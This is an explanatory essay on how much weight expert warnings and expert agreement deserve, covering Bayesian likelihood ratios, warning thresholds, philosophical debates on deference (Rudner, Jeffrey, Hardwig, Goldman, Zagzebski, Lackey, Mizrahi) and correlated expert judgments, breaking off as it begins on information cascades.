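# Expert alarm and expert argument: how much weight each should get in decisions

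## What an expert warning does and does not say

An expert warning is a statement by someone with specialist knowledge that a harm is likely enough, or bad enough, to deserve attention. Engineers warn about dams, physicians about drugs and forecasters about storms, and in September 2026 researchers at AI companies warned about AI. Governments, firms and individuals often act on such warnings, mostly without the training to redo the expert's work. Probability theory and the philosophy of science both bear on what they can reasonably conclude from a warning. Much of the practical evidence comes from weather forecasting, where warnings are frequent enough for researchers to check them against what happened.

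Suppose a minister hears that many experts on some technology are frightened, and can read a summary of their reasons but cannot follow the technical parts. The experts' alarm is the level of concern they express, apart from their reasons. Their argument is the reasons and evidence they state, which someone else can examine. Experts may also hold private evidence, which they know or perceive but have left out of the argument. If they hold none, the alarm may add nothing for a listener who fully understands the argument. The minister does not fully understand it, and so has to decide what the alarm itself is a sign of.

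### Four things in one signal

An expert's alarm combines the probability of the harm, its size, the expert's values and the expert's readiness to speak, without separating them. Suppose four specialists each tell a town council that they are seriously worried about a dam. The geologist puts the chance of a breach this winter at 30%, but expects it to flood only some fields. The hydrologist puts the chance at 1% and expects a breach to drown a village. The safety inspector puts it at about 0.1%, but believes that no financial saving could justify even that risk to life. The dam's designer has agreed with the hydrologist for years and is speaking up now only because retirement has made it easy. The council should respond differently to each warning, even though all four are worded the same way.

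Some official warning systems deliberately combine likelihood and impact. The UK Met Office sorts severe weather into four levels of each and assigns one of four colours to each of the sixteen combinations. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) describes the forecasters' first-guess tool, which gives yellow for a high likelihood of low-impact weather and amber for a low likelihood of high-impact weather. Nobody can work out both the likelihood and the impact from the colour alone. Economou and colleagues add that the people who issue warnings and the people who receive them stand to lose different things. When they tested the tool on winter rainfall in Devon, it produced fewer high-level warnings than a rule they had built around the losses of a generic member of the public.

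Philosophers call "dangerous" a thick concept, one that describes and evaluates at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives the example of "dangerous technology", a phrase that conveys both an uncertain prediction and a judgment about which risks are worth taking. Two experts can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether a technology is dangerous.

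### How far a warning should move a belief

Take the probability first. Bayes' rule, a theorem that goes back to the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, fixes how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then:

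odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The odds before the warning come from the base rate, which is how often the danger is real among comparable cases before anyone has warned of it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing the warning if the danger is real, divided by the probability of hearing it if the danger is not real. For a medical test, this is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes’ Theorem*, 2003).

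Suppose that 2% of dangers of a certain sort turn out to be real, and that an expert warns in 80% of the real cases and in 10% of the others. The odds beforehand are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8. The odds after a warning are therefore 8 to 49, which is a probability of 8/57, about 14%. Counting a thousand cases gives the same result:

| | Danger real | Danger not real | Total |
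|---|---|---|---|
| Expert warns | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Expert stays silent | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 114 warnings, 16 are right, or about one in seven. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they mistake the expert's 80% detection rate for the probability that this danger is real. It would be just as wrong to dismiss the expert because most of the warnings are false, since the warning has made the danger seven times as probable as it was, and silence would have cut its probability to less than half of one percent.

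The weight a warning deserves depends on how much more often the expert warns when a danger is real than when it is not. An expert who warns about everything catches every real danger, but warns equally often in both cases (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the warnings should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. A listener who remembers only the expert's successes cannot compare the two rates.

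The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are often hard to estimate. Hospitals and weather services can count past cases. For a new technology, somebody has to choose which past cases are comparable, and the choice matters a great deal. With the same likelihood ratio of 8, a base rate of 1% leads to a probability of about 7%, and a base rate of 10% to about 47%. People who disagree about the base rate can sometimes still agree on the likelihood ratio, and then they can at least use the rule to see where they disagree. With an unprecedented danger, they may have to guess both.

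### The warning threshold

The expert's rates of true and false alarms depend partly on knowledge and partly on how sure the expert wants to be before speaking. A short derivation separates the two. Let p be the expert's probability that the danger is real, C the cost of a false alarm, and L the cost of a miss, meaning the extra loss when a real danger comes without a warning. If the expert warns, the expected cost of error is (1 − p)C. If the expert stays silent, it is pL. Warning is the cheaper course when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

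p > C/(C + L)

The right-hand side is the warning threshold, which depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives a medical example. A doctor who treats every patient with at least a 5% risk of a disease implicitly counts an untreated case as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment.

A low threshold for warning produces many false alarms even when the expert's judgment is excellent. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, show this with Aesop's shepherd. Six villagers who run up the hill for an hour at $10 each lose $60, and a wolf that takes three sheep costs them $600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is at least 10% ($60/$600). Up to 90% of his shouts could then be false, even if he is honest and careful. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke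 detector principle*, similarly explains needless anxiety, pain and vomiting as false alarms from bodily defences that must not miss a real threat.

Now let C = 1 and L = 99. The threshold is 1/100, so the minister learns from the warning alone only that the expert puts the danger above 1%. Suppose the precautions would come out of the minister's budget and, given the minister's own costs, acting is worthwhile only if the danger is above 10%. The warning does not settle whether to act, because the true figure might be 2% or 60%, and the expert would have given the warning at either.

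A track record helps the minister interpret a warning. If this is the expert from the table, the risk averages 14% when they warn, and the minister should act. The minister still loses information by relying on the average, and would rather act on the cases at 60% and hold back on those at 2%. Silence from such an easily alarmed expert is very informative, because it means that someone who would have warned at a 1% risk saw no reason to.

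An expert who is quick to warn may have a high L because the expert cares more than the minister does about this sort of harm, or because the expert knows that the harm would be larger than the minister supposes. The minister can keep the 10% threshold in the first case, but should lower it in the second, because the minister has underestimated the harm. The alarm alone does not show which is true, so the minister has to ask before discounting the warning.

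The gap between thresholds is large in practice. In *The Value in Probabilities for Aerodrome Forecasts*, Keith and Mason (2002) studied Australian forecasters who give airlines a yes-or-no forecast of cloud or visibility so poor that an aircraft must carry fuel for an alternative airport. During the trial, the forecasters also recorded how likely they thought such weather was. From the pattern of hits and false alarms, Keith and Mason inferred that the Melbourne forecasters predicted such weather once its probability reached about 2%, and they attributed this to how the forecasters saw the consequences of a miss. For a flight from Singapore, the airline Qantas put the cost of a false alarm at $1,390 and that of a miss at $10,535, which makes the right threshold 11.7%. For a short flight from Sydney, the right threshold was 0.8%. The forecasters' threshold was therefore too low for the Singapore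 flight and too high for the Sydney flight, though both might land at the same time. Forecasters within a single office also differed in how cautious they were.

Experts' threshold for issuing a warning can also change over time when their knowledge does not. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, examined US tornado warnings from 1986 to 2016. Forecasters warned in advance of 70% of tornadoes in 2011, 53% in 2013 and 50% in 2016, but the share of false alarms fell too. Brooks and Correia used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two situations apart from the willingness to say yes, and concluded that skill had held steady while the threshold rose. They link the rise to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011. Their model rests on some arbitrary assumptions, but warnings of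 severe thunderstorms, which had drawn no such calls, barely changed in 2012, which supports their conclusion. A change in the volume of expert alarm from year to year could likewise reflect a change in what experts know or in their threshold for warning.

The probability at which an expert starts to warn can also depend on how they expect the public to react to false alarms. Roulston and Smith considered a public that heeds warnings less often the more of them prove false. In their simplest model, forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and compliance rises in step with the warning threshold. For a precaution that costs little compared with the huge loss it prevents, the best threshold is then about 58%. It would be close to zero if false alarms didn't reduce compliance. Two experts who agree about the danger and share the same values may therefore start warning at very different probabilities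 because one of them expects people to stop listening.

### Rudner and Jeffrey on who should set the threshold

If every warning contains a threshold, and every threshold contains a judgment about how bad a mistake would be, someone has to make that judgment. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Rudner (1953) argued that scientists make such judgments as part of their work. The common view at the time was that values may guide which problems scientists choose, but not how they assess the answers. Rudner's argument was that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and since evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, they must decide when it is strong enough. That decision, he wrote, "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". A scientist should demand far more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles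 is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be, before the first atomic test, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted the reasoning but used it to reject its first premise. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A physician wants to inoculate a child and a veterinarian wants to inoculate a monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but too weak for the child, so a scientist who simply declares the batch safe or unsafe must fail one of them. Adopting the strictest standard would be wrong for everybody with less at stake. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report a probability instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and let the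 physician and the veterinarian each weigh the consequences of a mistake.

Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which requires the same kind of value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He acknowledged that his own position needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability, would be hard to put into practice, and does not resemble actual science, whose textbooks print laws without a probability attached. He allowed that these difficulties might be fatal to his position, though they would not make Rudner's correct.

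Jeffrey seems to be right on the narrow point, since a person can be 70% confident of rain, and pack accordingly, without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. Later critics have argued for Rudner's view on other grounds. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, looked at studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists disagreed over many tissue samples, and classing the doubtful ones as cancerous, or as benign, favours one kind of error before anyone computes a probability. *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (Steele 2012) revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. The Australian forecasters, for example, reported to the nearest 10%, so a forecaster who believed 5% had to choose between 0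 and 10, and the consequences of each error are an obvious basis for that choice. Gregor Betz replies that scientists can avoid most such judgments by stating their uncertainty openly, with a range or a verbal grade where a precise figure would mislead. That solves the rounding problem but does less to resolve how the doubtful tissue samples should be classed.

The two positions lead a minister to ask different questions about a warning. If Rudner is right, experts who say "this is dangerous" have already decided how much proof is enough, so the minister should ask which mistake they were trying to avoid and how much worse they thought it was than the opposite mistake. It would help to ask how low the probability of harm would have had to be for them to keep quiet. On Jeffrey's view, the minister should ask for the probability itself and a separate estimate of the size of the harm, and compare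 them with the government's own costs.

Some evidence supports Jeffrey's advice. Keith and Mason estimated that errors in the yes-or-no forecast cost the Singapore flight $231 on average. Perfectly reliable probabilities, used with the right threshold, would have reduced this to $128, and the forecasters' actual probabilities, which ran too high, to $135. The forecasters' probabilities would therefore have saved nearly as much as perfectly reliable ones. But these forecasters had spent years learning within hours whether each forecast was right. An expert on a danger that has never occurred has had no such practice, so the minister should expect a larger error in that expert's probability.

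## Theory: what an expert's opinion adds once the arguments are known

Once a listener understands an expert's reasons, the expert's opinion may add little. Yudkowsky (2007) defends this idea in *Argument Screens Off Authority* with two scenarios about a listener called Arthur. In the first, a famous geologist named Barry and a delinquent teenager named Charles each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. In the second, David and Ernie each make a surprising claim about physics and give the best argument they can. David's argument is detailed and has references, while Ernie's depends on leaps of faith. Arthur thinks David's claim is 90% likely to be true and Ernie's 10%.

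Arthur then asks for the missing information. Barry and Charles give equally good technical arguments with references that check out, and David and Ernie turn out to have much the same credentials. Barry should now have at most a small lead over Charles, but David should keep a large lead over Ernie. Someone who fully understands an argument has little reason to ask who made it, but the argument is still worth asking for when only the speaker is known.

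### Screening off

In probability theory, one piece of evidence screens off another when the other adds nothing once the first is known. Yudkowsky's example is a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and should still say 90% on learning that it is also night, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Yudkowsky thinks truth, argument and expert opinion are related in a similar way. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and good arguments persuade experts. If H is the claim that a danger is real, A the argument and E the expert's opinion, then:

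P(H | A, E) = P(H | A)

The vertical bar means "given". The conditions for this equation are easier to see when Bayes' rule is written in odds:

odds given A and E = odds given A × P(E | H, A) / P(E | not H, A)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio of the expert's opinion among cases that share the same argument. The argument screens off the opinion when this ratio is 1, meaning that, given the argument, the expert is equally likely to be alarmed whether or not the danger is real. For the ratio to be 1 in general, the expert must have no private evidence, and the reader must be able to judge the argument as well as the expert can.

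### When the expert has private evidence

Suppose a published report puts the chance that a dam will fail at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. An inspector has read the report, but has also walked along the dam and noticed things that are hard to put into writing. Among dams with reports like this one, inspectors are alarmed about 60% of those that later fail and 20% of those that don't. Alarm is three times as common for dams that fail, so it raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%. Calm is half as common for dams that fail (40% compared with 80%), so if the inspector is calm, the probability falls to 11%. An inspector who had only read the report would be alarmed equally often in both groups, so a reader who understood the report should stay at 20% however frightened that inspector was.

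Yudkowsky accepts that a listener always has to rely on authority to some extent. A leading expert is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and a listener who hears the evidence a lesser expert considered still doesn't learn what that expert missed. A commenter on the essay added that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that people usually give authority too much credit when they can partly evaluate the argument themselves.

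If the commenter is right, experts usually have private evidence, and the equation describes an ideal they can approach by putting more of what they know into the argument. A listener can help by asking what else the expert has seen. Whatever the expert can state becomes part of A, so the opinion adds less.

### When the reader is a worse judge of the argument

A reader who has all the evidence may still be unable to tell whether an argument is sound. Suppose a reader correctly identifies 70% of sound arguments and 70% of unsound ones, while an expert correctly identifies 90% of each. Their errors are independent, and before either reads the argument, it is as likely to be sound as unsound. The reader judges it sound and the expert judges it unsound.

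If the argument is sound, the reader is right and the expert wrong, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If it is unsound, the reader is wrong and the expert right, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The probability that it is sound is therefore 0.07/(0.07 + 0.27), or about 21%. The same method gives the other three results:

| Reader's verdict | Expert's verdict | Probability that the argument is sound |
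|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 95% |
| Sound | Unsound | 21% |
| Unsound | Sound | 79% |
| Unsound | Unsound | 5% |

After studying the argument alone, the reader put the probability that it is sound at 70%. The expert's opinion lowers this to 21%, even though it contains no new evidence about the danger. The reader's own verdict still counts, because the expert's verdict alone would have given 10%. The probability that the argument is sound is different from the probability of the danger. Someone who rejects an argument for a danger should return to the estimate they would have made without it, which may not be low.

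The result depends on how well readers know their own ability. A reader who is right 70% of the time but believes they are right 95% of the time will calculate a 68% probability that the argument is sound, instead of 21%, and side against the expert. A reader who does no better than a coin toss should ignore their own verdict and use 10%. The result also depends on the assumption that the reader's errors are independent of the expert's. If the reader makes every mistake the expert makes, plus some others, they disagree only when the expert is right, so the probability that the argument is sound is zero.

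Yudkowsky's conclusion applies only to a listener who knows enough to follow the technical argument, since to anyone else the argument is just impressive noise. He also named global warming as a subject on which people should not try to check the evidence themselves, because there are too many observations to assess. But people often cannot tell whether they know enough. Another commenter observed in 2024 that popular cranks win debates partly because their audiences wrongly believe they can follow all the technical points.

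### Hardwig and Goldman on depending on experts

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued that nearly everyone is a layperson on nearly every subject. Hardwig held that a layperson can rationally believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it, even if they can't gather, assess or understand the expert's evidence. Laypeople may raise objections, but they have to let the expert judge them, so "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". Hardwig allowed exceptions for experts who are biased, lying or giving in to pressure from colleagues, and thought that laypeople should suspend belief where possible if the experts are divided.

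Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. No single reader could check all of an argument like that.

Hardwig also made the odder claim that the layperson's reasons are not evidence for the proposition the expert believes. He argued that the case for the proposition is no stronger after the layperson learns that the expert has evidence for it. This is true for someone who already has the expert's evidence, because that evidence screens off the expert's opinion. The layperson lacks that evidence, so the opinion can change the odds for them. Almassi (2007) argues in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* that Hardwig's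 insight about dependence holds without the claim about evidence, and Worsnip says in *Deference to Experts* that recent work has moved away from that claim.

A harder problem for Hardwig is how laypeople can know whom to trust. He said they can ask other experts. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, urges caution about this answer because experts in parts of forensic science and psychology have vouched for one another when nobody had rigorously tested their field's main assumptions.

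Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, tried to show that a novice's trust in experts need not be blind. He listed five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments each makes, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. On bias, he cited a finding that 38% of studies of new cancer drugs sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

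Goldman's account of arguments is the most useful part for a minister who cannot follow the technical details. Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot check. But the novice may notice that one expert answers every point the other makes, while the other leaves objections unanswered. This is some evidence that the first expert knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. The novice is then using the argument to estimate how much weight the expert's opinion deserves, without judging whether the argument is sound. Goldman adds that quick, smooth answers can come from coaching or practice in debate.

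He thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, even though a novice seems unable to judge whether an expert's answers are right. Some statements that only experts can assess today will be easy for anyone to check later. In 2000, few people could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right probably has knowledge that the novice lacks. This method works well for astronomers and weather forecasters, but it is much less useful for warnings about a new danger when none of the important predictions can be checked yet, although the expert may have made smaller ones that can.

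*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) questions whether novices can reliably move from uncertainty to a better-justified judgment in this way. That doubt seems reasonable when two well-qualified experts disagree and neither has a track record to examine. But Goldman claimed only that novices can sometimes have good reasons to trust one expert more than another. A minister has such a reason if she learns that one of the experts has a financial interest or has ignored the main objection.

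### Zagzebski and Lackey on replacing or weighing one's own reasons

Once the minister has found a trustworthy expert, they have to decide what to do with their own view. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, holds that an authority's belief should replace the listener's other reasons, not just be added to them. This is called pre-emption. A person should defer in this way if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working alone. The authority's word then screens off the listener's reasons, which is the reverse of what Yudkowsky described.

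The main argument for pre-emption comes from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law. Zagzebski built her theory on his theory of political authority. Suppose someone gives an authority's view extra weight but sometimes still overrules it. When they end up agreeing with the authority, they do as well as it does, but when they overrule it, they still make mistakes at their own higher rate. If the reader in the table gives way to the expert in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, the reader is right 80% of the time. If the reader always gives way, the figure is 90%.

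Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that a person could be right just as often by treating the authority's word as evidence strong enough to outweigh everything else. The table supports her, because a reader who combines the two verdicts correctly always ends up on the expert's side of 50%, and so is right as often as a reader who defers completely. Raz's argument therefore gives people a reason to avoid weighing evidence badly, but not to stop weighing it.

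Lackey's most serious objection concerns absurd claims. If a trusted pastor says that women are morally inferior to men, pre-emption seems to require a congregant to set aside all their evidence to the contrary. Zagzebski had discussed a similar case, in which a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and answered that the patient could stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey points out that the patient can recognise the advice as absurd only by comparing it with what they already know, which is a form of weighing. Weighing handles such cases easily. If the patient's background knowledge gives the advice a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and the doctor's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 9, the probability rises only to about 0.09%.

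Lackey also asks what a believer in pre-emption should do when two authorities disagree, since choosing the better-supported view would again mean weighing evidence. She concludes that experts are advisers whose testimony is always one piece of evidence among others. An adviser should be able to explain the conclusion and answer questions about it. Lackey imagines an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, knowing only that a competent colleague said so. The oncologist may know that the diagnosis is right but cannot explain the reasons for it, so Lackey thinks it is improper for the oncologist to flatly assert it.

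She suggests that, when experts disagree, laypeople can at least tell who explains the subject clearly and listens well. This is the weakest part of her account, because a persuasive crank may do both. Those qualities make an adviser more useful, but they are weak evidence that the adviser is right unless the listener can also test the explanation.

Ward objects to pre-emption because belief comes in degrees. An expert may be more likely to be right than an uneducated guess and still not be reliable enough to believe. In the English murder case *R v Dallagher*, a witness told the jury that he was "absolutely convinced" that the defendant's ear had left a mark on the victim's window. The judge said that the jury could convict on this evidence alone if they were sure it was correct. Ear-print comparison was then new and primitive, and nothing before the jury could have shown that the witness's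 confidence was justified. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial, and the case collapsed when DNA from the mark turned out not to be Dallagher's. A jury following pre-emption might have adopted the witness's certainty.

The philosopher Arnon Keren noted that a listener who disagrees with an authority can also suspend judgment. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too, and is better placed to know when to do so. Ward answers that the authority decides on evidence the listener does not have. The witness in *Dallagher* might have had good private reasons to be certain, but the jury had no good reason to think so.

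Worsnip sets out the best case for pre-emption, which is practical. An ideal reasoner would give their own judgment a small weight, but real people overestimate themselves, like the reader who mistakes 70% accuracy for 95%, and may do better by giving it none. Worsnip finds complete deference most plausible when the reader is not competent to assess the evidence at all, or when nearly all the genuine experts agree.

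Whether a minister defers to the expert or weighs both verdicts matters more for deciding whether to act than for deciding who is probably right. Suppose the argument in the table is for a danger, the minister has no other reason to expect that danger, and precautions are worthwhile above a probability of 15%. A minister who replaces their own judgment with the expert's verdict will put the probability of the danger at 10% and do nothing. One who weighs both verdicts will put it at 21% and take precautions, while still thinking that the expert is probably right.

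### Why a recipient should not adopt an expert's likelihood ratio

Some experts state the strength of their evidence as a number. For example, a forensic scientist might tell a court that a match between two glass fragments is 1,000 times more probable if they came from the same window than if they did not. Several writers on forensic science have advised jurors to multiply their own prior odds by that figure. The statisticians Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, call this a hybrid that departs from Bayesian reasoning, because it combines the juror's prior odds with the expert's likelihood ratio. The juror's evidence is the expert's statement of "1,000", so the juror, like anyone given an expert's figure, should multiply by their own likelihood ratio for that statement.

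The recipient must therefore estimate how often this expert would say "1,000" if the fragments came from the same window, and how often if they did not. Suppose that in tests with known answers, experts using the method gave a figure of about 1,000 for 40 of 100 matching pairs and for 2 of 100 pairs that did not match. The recipient's ratio is then about 20. If the prior odds are 1 to 99, the expert's figure gives a probability of 91% that the fragments came from the same window, while the recipient's gives 17%. The possibility of error also limits how much any statement can show. If experts wrongly report such a strong match in 1% of the cases where there is none, the recipient's ratio cannot exceed 100, whatever number the expert gives.

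Lund and Iyer consider a similar case in which the recipient has never seen any tests of the method. The recipient vaguely expects high figures for matching glass and low figures for other glass, but is very unsure how widely each will vary. Even extreme figures from the expert then have little effect on the recipient's belief, though the effect depends on the starting assumptions and would be larger for someone with more initial faith in forensic science. Lund and Iyer conclude that experts should report how their method performed in tests. A juror who does not understand how glass is analysed can still understand that the method's users made no false matches in 100 blind trials.

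A second danger is counting the same evidence twice. In *R v Weighman*, a forensic scientist compared the defendant's face with an image from a security camera and said the similarities strongly supported an identification. The Court of Appeal found this sufficient for a conviction together with the jury's own view of the images. But as Ward notes, the jurors were looking at the same facial features as the scientist, so what they saw was not additional evidence. Someone who has already raised their estimate of a danger after reading an expert's argument makes the same mistake if they then give the expert's opinion its full weight as well, as though the expert had reached it on other grounds.

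The recipient's ratio will equal the expert's if tests show that the expert's stated figures are accurate and the recipient has not already counted the evidence behind them. Few experts who warn of unprecedented dangers can offer such tests.

### Mizrahi's case against appeals to expert opinion

All these positions assume that an expert's opinion is worth something to a person who cannot check it. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi has disputed this since 2013. *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?* (Mizrahi 2019) restates his argument that appeals to expert opinion are weak because an expert's belief in a claim does not make the claim significantly more likely to be true. He bases this on studies of expert performance, which suggest that experts in many fields do little better than novices, or even than chance, at forecasting, diagnosis and decisions under uncertainty. He compares experts to a watch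 that is right 55% of the time, which nobody would trust.

Mizrahi adds in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts have much the same biases as everyone else. Trained police drivers overrate their own driving about as much as novice police drivers do. Irrelevant starting figures influence the valuations of both estate agents and students, and the order in which philosophers read moral puzzles affects their answers.

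Mizrahi reports that Douglas Walton criticised him for leaving out other premises that a proper appeal to expertise needs, and that Markus Seidel called him a radical sceptic about expertise. David Botting objected that an expert who does no better than a novice may still do better than chance. Mizrahi answers that novices know nothing about the subject, so they must be guessing, and that guessers are right half the time.

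Botting has the stronger argument in this exchange. Novices often know something, like the reader who judges arguments correctly 70% of the time, and an expert who was only as accurate as that reader would still provide evidence. Guessing also doesn't give a 50% success rate when a question has more than two possible answers. A biased judgment can still contain information, so the findings on bias don't settle the matter either. For example, an estate agent influenced by a misleading asking price may still value houses far more accurately than someone picking numbers at random.

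Mizrahi also treats an expert's opinion as untrustworthy unless it makes a claim more likely to be true than false. This confuses the strength of evidence with the probability that results from it. A warning that raised the probability of a danger from 2% to 14%, as in the earlier example, would be worthless by Mizrahi's standard, even though it could justify precautions.

Mizrahi's scepticism is still useful as a demand for evidence about particular kinds of expert. The Australian airport forecasters had demonstrable skill, so an airline had good reason to act on their opinions without understanding the meteorology. In fields where tests have found no advantage over informed laypeople, an expert's credentials should add little weight to their opinion. For a new danger, there may be no direct test of the experts, and a minister has to estimate their advantage from their record on the most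 similar questions that have been checked.

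## Theory: how much agreement among experts counts when they are not independent

A thousand specialists who give the same warning provide a thousand separate pieces of evidence only if their judgments are independent. The oldest mathematical argument for giving weight to the number of experts who agree is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Suppose the members are equally reliable, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent. Adding members (two at a time, to avoid ties) then makes the majority more reliable, and the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

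If eleven independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the probability that a majority (six or more) is right is about 75%. For 101 such judges, it is about 98%. The theorem also works in reverse. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time, which is worse than any single judge.

Two judges are independent, as the term is used here, if once we know whether the danger is real, learning one judge's answer tells us nothing more about the other's. Independent judges can still agree often. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that reliable people often agree just because they are often right. Two independent experts who are each right five times in six will agree 72% of the time, and when they do, the probability that they are right rises from 83% to 96%.

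Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, accept that larger groups are more reliable, but think the conclusion that huge groups are infallible comes from unjustified premises. They also see a tension between independence and competence. Judges who have read the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes when it is misleading. If we look only at the questions on which the evidence misleads them, their remaining errors might be independent, but each judge is more likely to be wrong than right there.

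### The effective number of experts

For numerical estimates, a short derivation shows how much a shared error costs. Suppose n experts each estimate the height of next winter's worst flood. Their estimates are unbiased and equally accurate, each with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two experts have the same correlation, r. The variance of their average is then:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

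The average of m independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts, meaning how many independent experts would be as informative as this group:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Experts | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.54 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 2.70 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 3.26 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 9.91 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
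| No limit | 10 | 3.33 | 1.67 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of a thousand experts is only as accurate as the average of about 3.3 independent ones, and a million experts would do hardly any better. Each expert's error is partly their own and partly shared by the group. Averaging cancels the individual parts but leaves the shared part, which has a variance of rσ², where r is the correlation and σ² is the variance of one expert's error. The effective number of independent experts can therefore never exceed 1/r. If one expert is typically wrong by a metre, the average of a thousand would be wrong by about 3 centimetres if their errors were independent, but by about 55 centimetres at a correlation of 0.3.

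Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, with special attention to jointly normal errors. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each added source can fall very rapidly. The simple formula also assumes equal accuracy and equal correlations. If some experts are better than others, or belong to separate schools of thought, a plain average is not the best way to combine their judgments.

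The minister's main difficulty is that nobody can work out r from a single set of estimates. A shared error moves all the estimates together, so experts may agree closely and still all be a metre too low. Measuring r requires the experts' estimates on a series of past questions with known answers. Without these, the minister has to guess r, and the table shows how much the result depends on that guess.

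Experts can sometimes say what information they share. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. Suppose two engineers each estimate a dam's strength by averaging ten concrete samples, six of which are the same. Their errors have a correlation of 0.6, so the average of their estimates is as precise as that of 1.25 independent engineers, or 12.5 samples. A minister who obtained the measurements would have fourteen separate samples. Asking for the evidence therefore recovers some information that is lost by averaging the two opinions.

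### Why unanimity can be weak evidence

The formula does not apply directly to yes-or-no warnings, but shared errors affect those too. If the eleven judges, each right 60% of the time, are independent, each "danger" vote multiplies the odds of danger by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each "no danger" vote divides them by 1.5. A seven-to-four vote for danger therefore multiplies the odds by about 3.4, and a unanimous vote by about 86.

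Now suppose there is a 30% chance that all eleven took their answer from one source that is right 60% of the time, and a 70% chance that they worked independently. The majority is right about 71% of the time, and no increase in the size of the group could raise that above 88%. A unanimous warning now multiplies the odds by only about 1.5, as much as one judge's warning would. Eleven independent judges this fallible would almost never all agree, so they likely used the same source. The seven-to-four vote still multiplies the odds by 3.4, because judges who had all copied one source could not have split. Unanimity is weaker evidence of a shared source among judges who are right 99% of the time, since they would usually agree even when working independently.

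### How a cascade forms

Experts can also come to share an error by listening to one another. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly and nobody cares about fitting in. In an information cascade, each person's best choice is to follow the people who went before, whatever their own evidence suggests. Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar model of herd behaviour.

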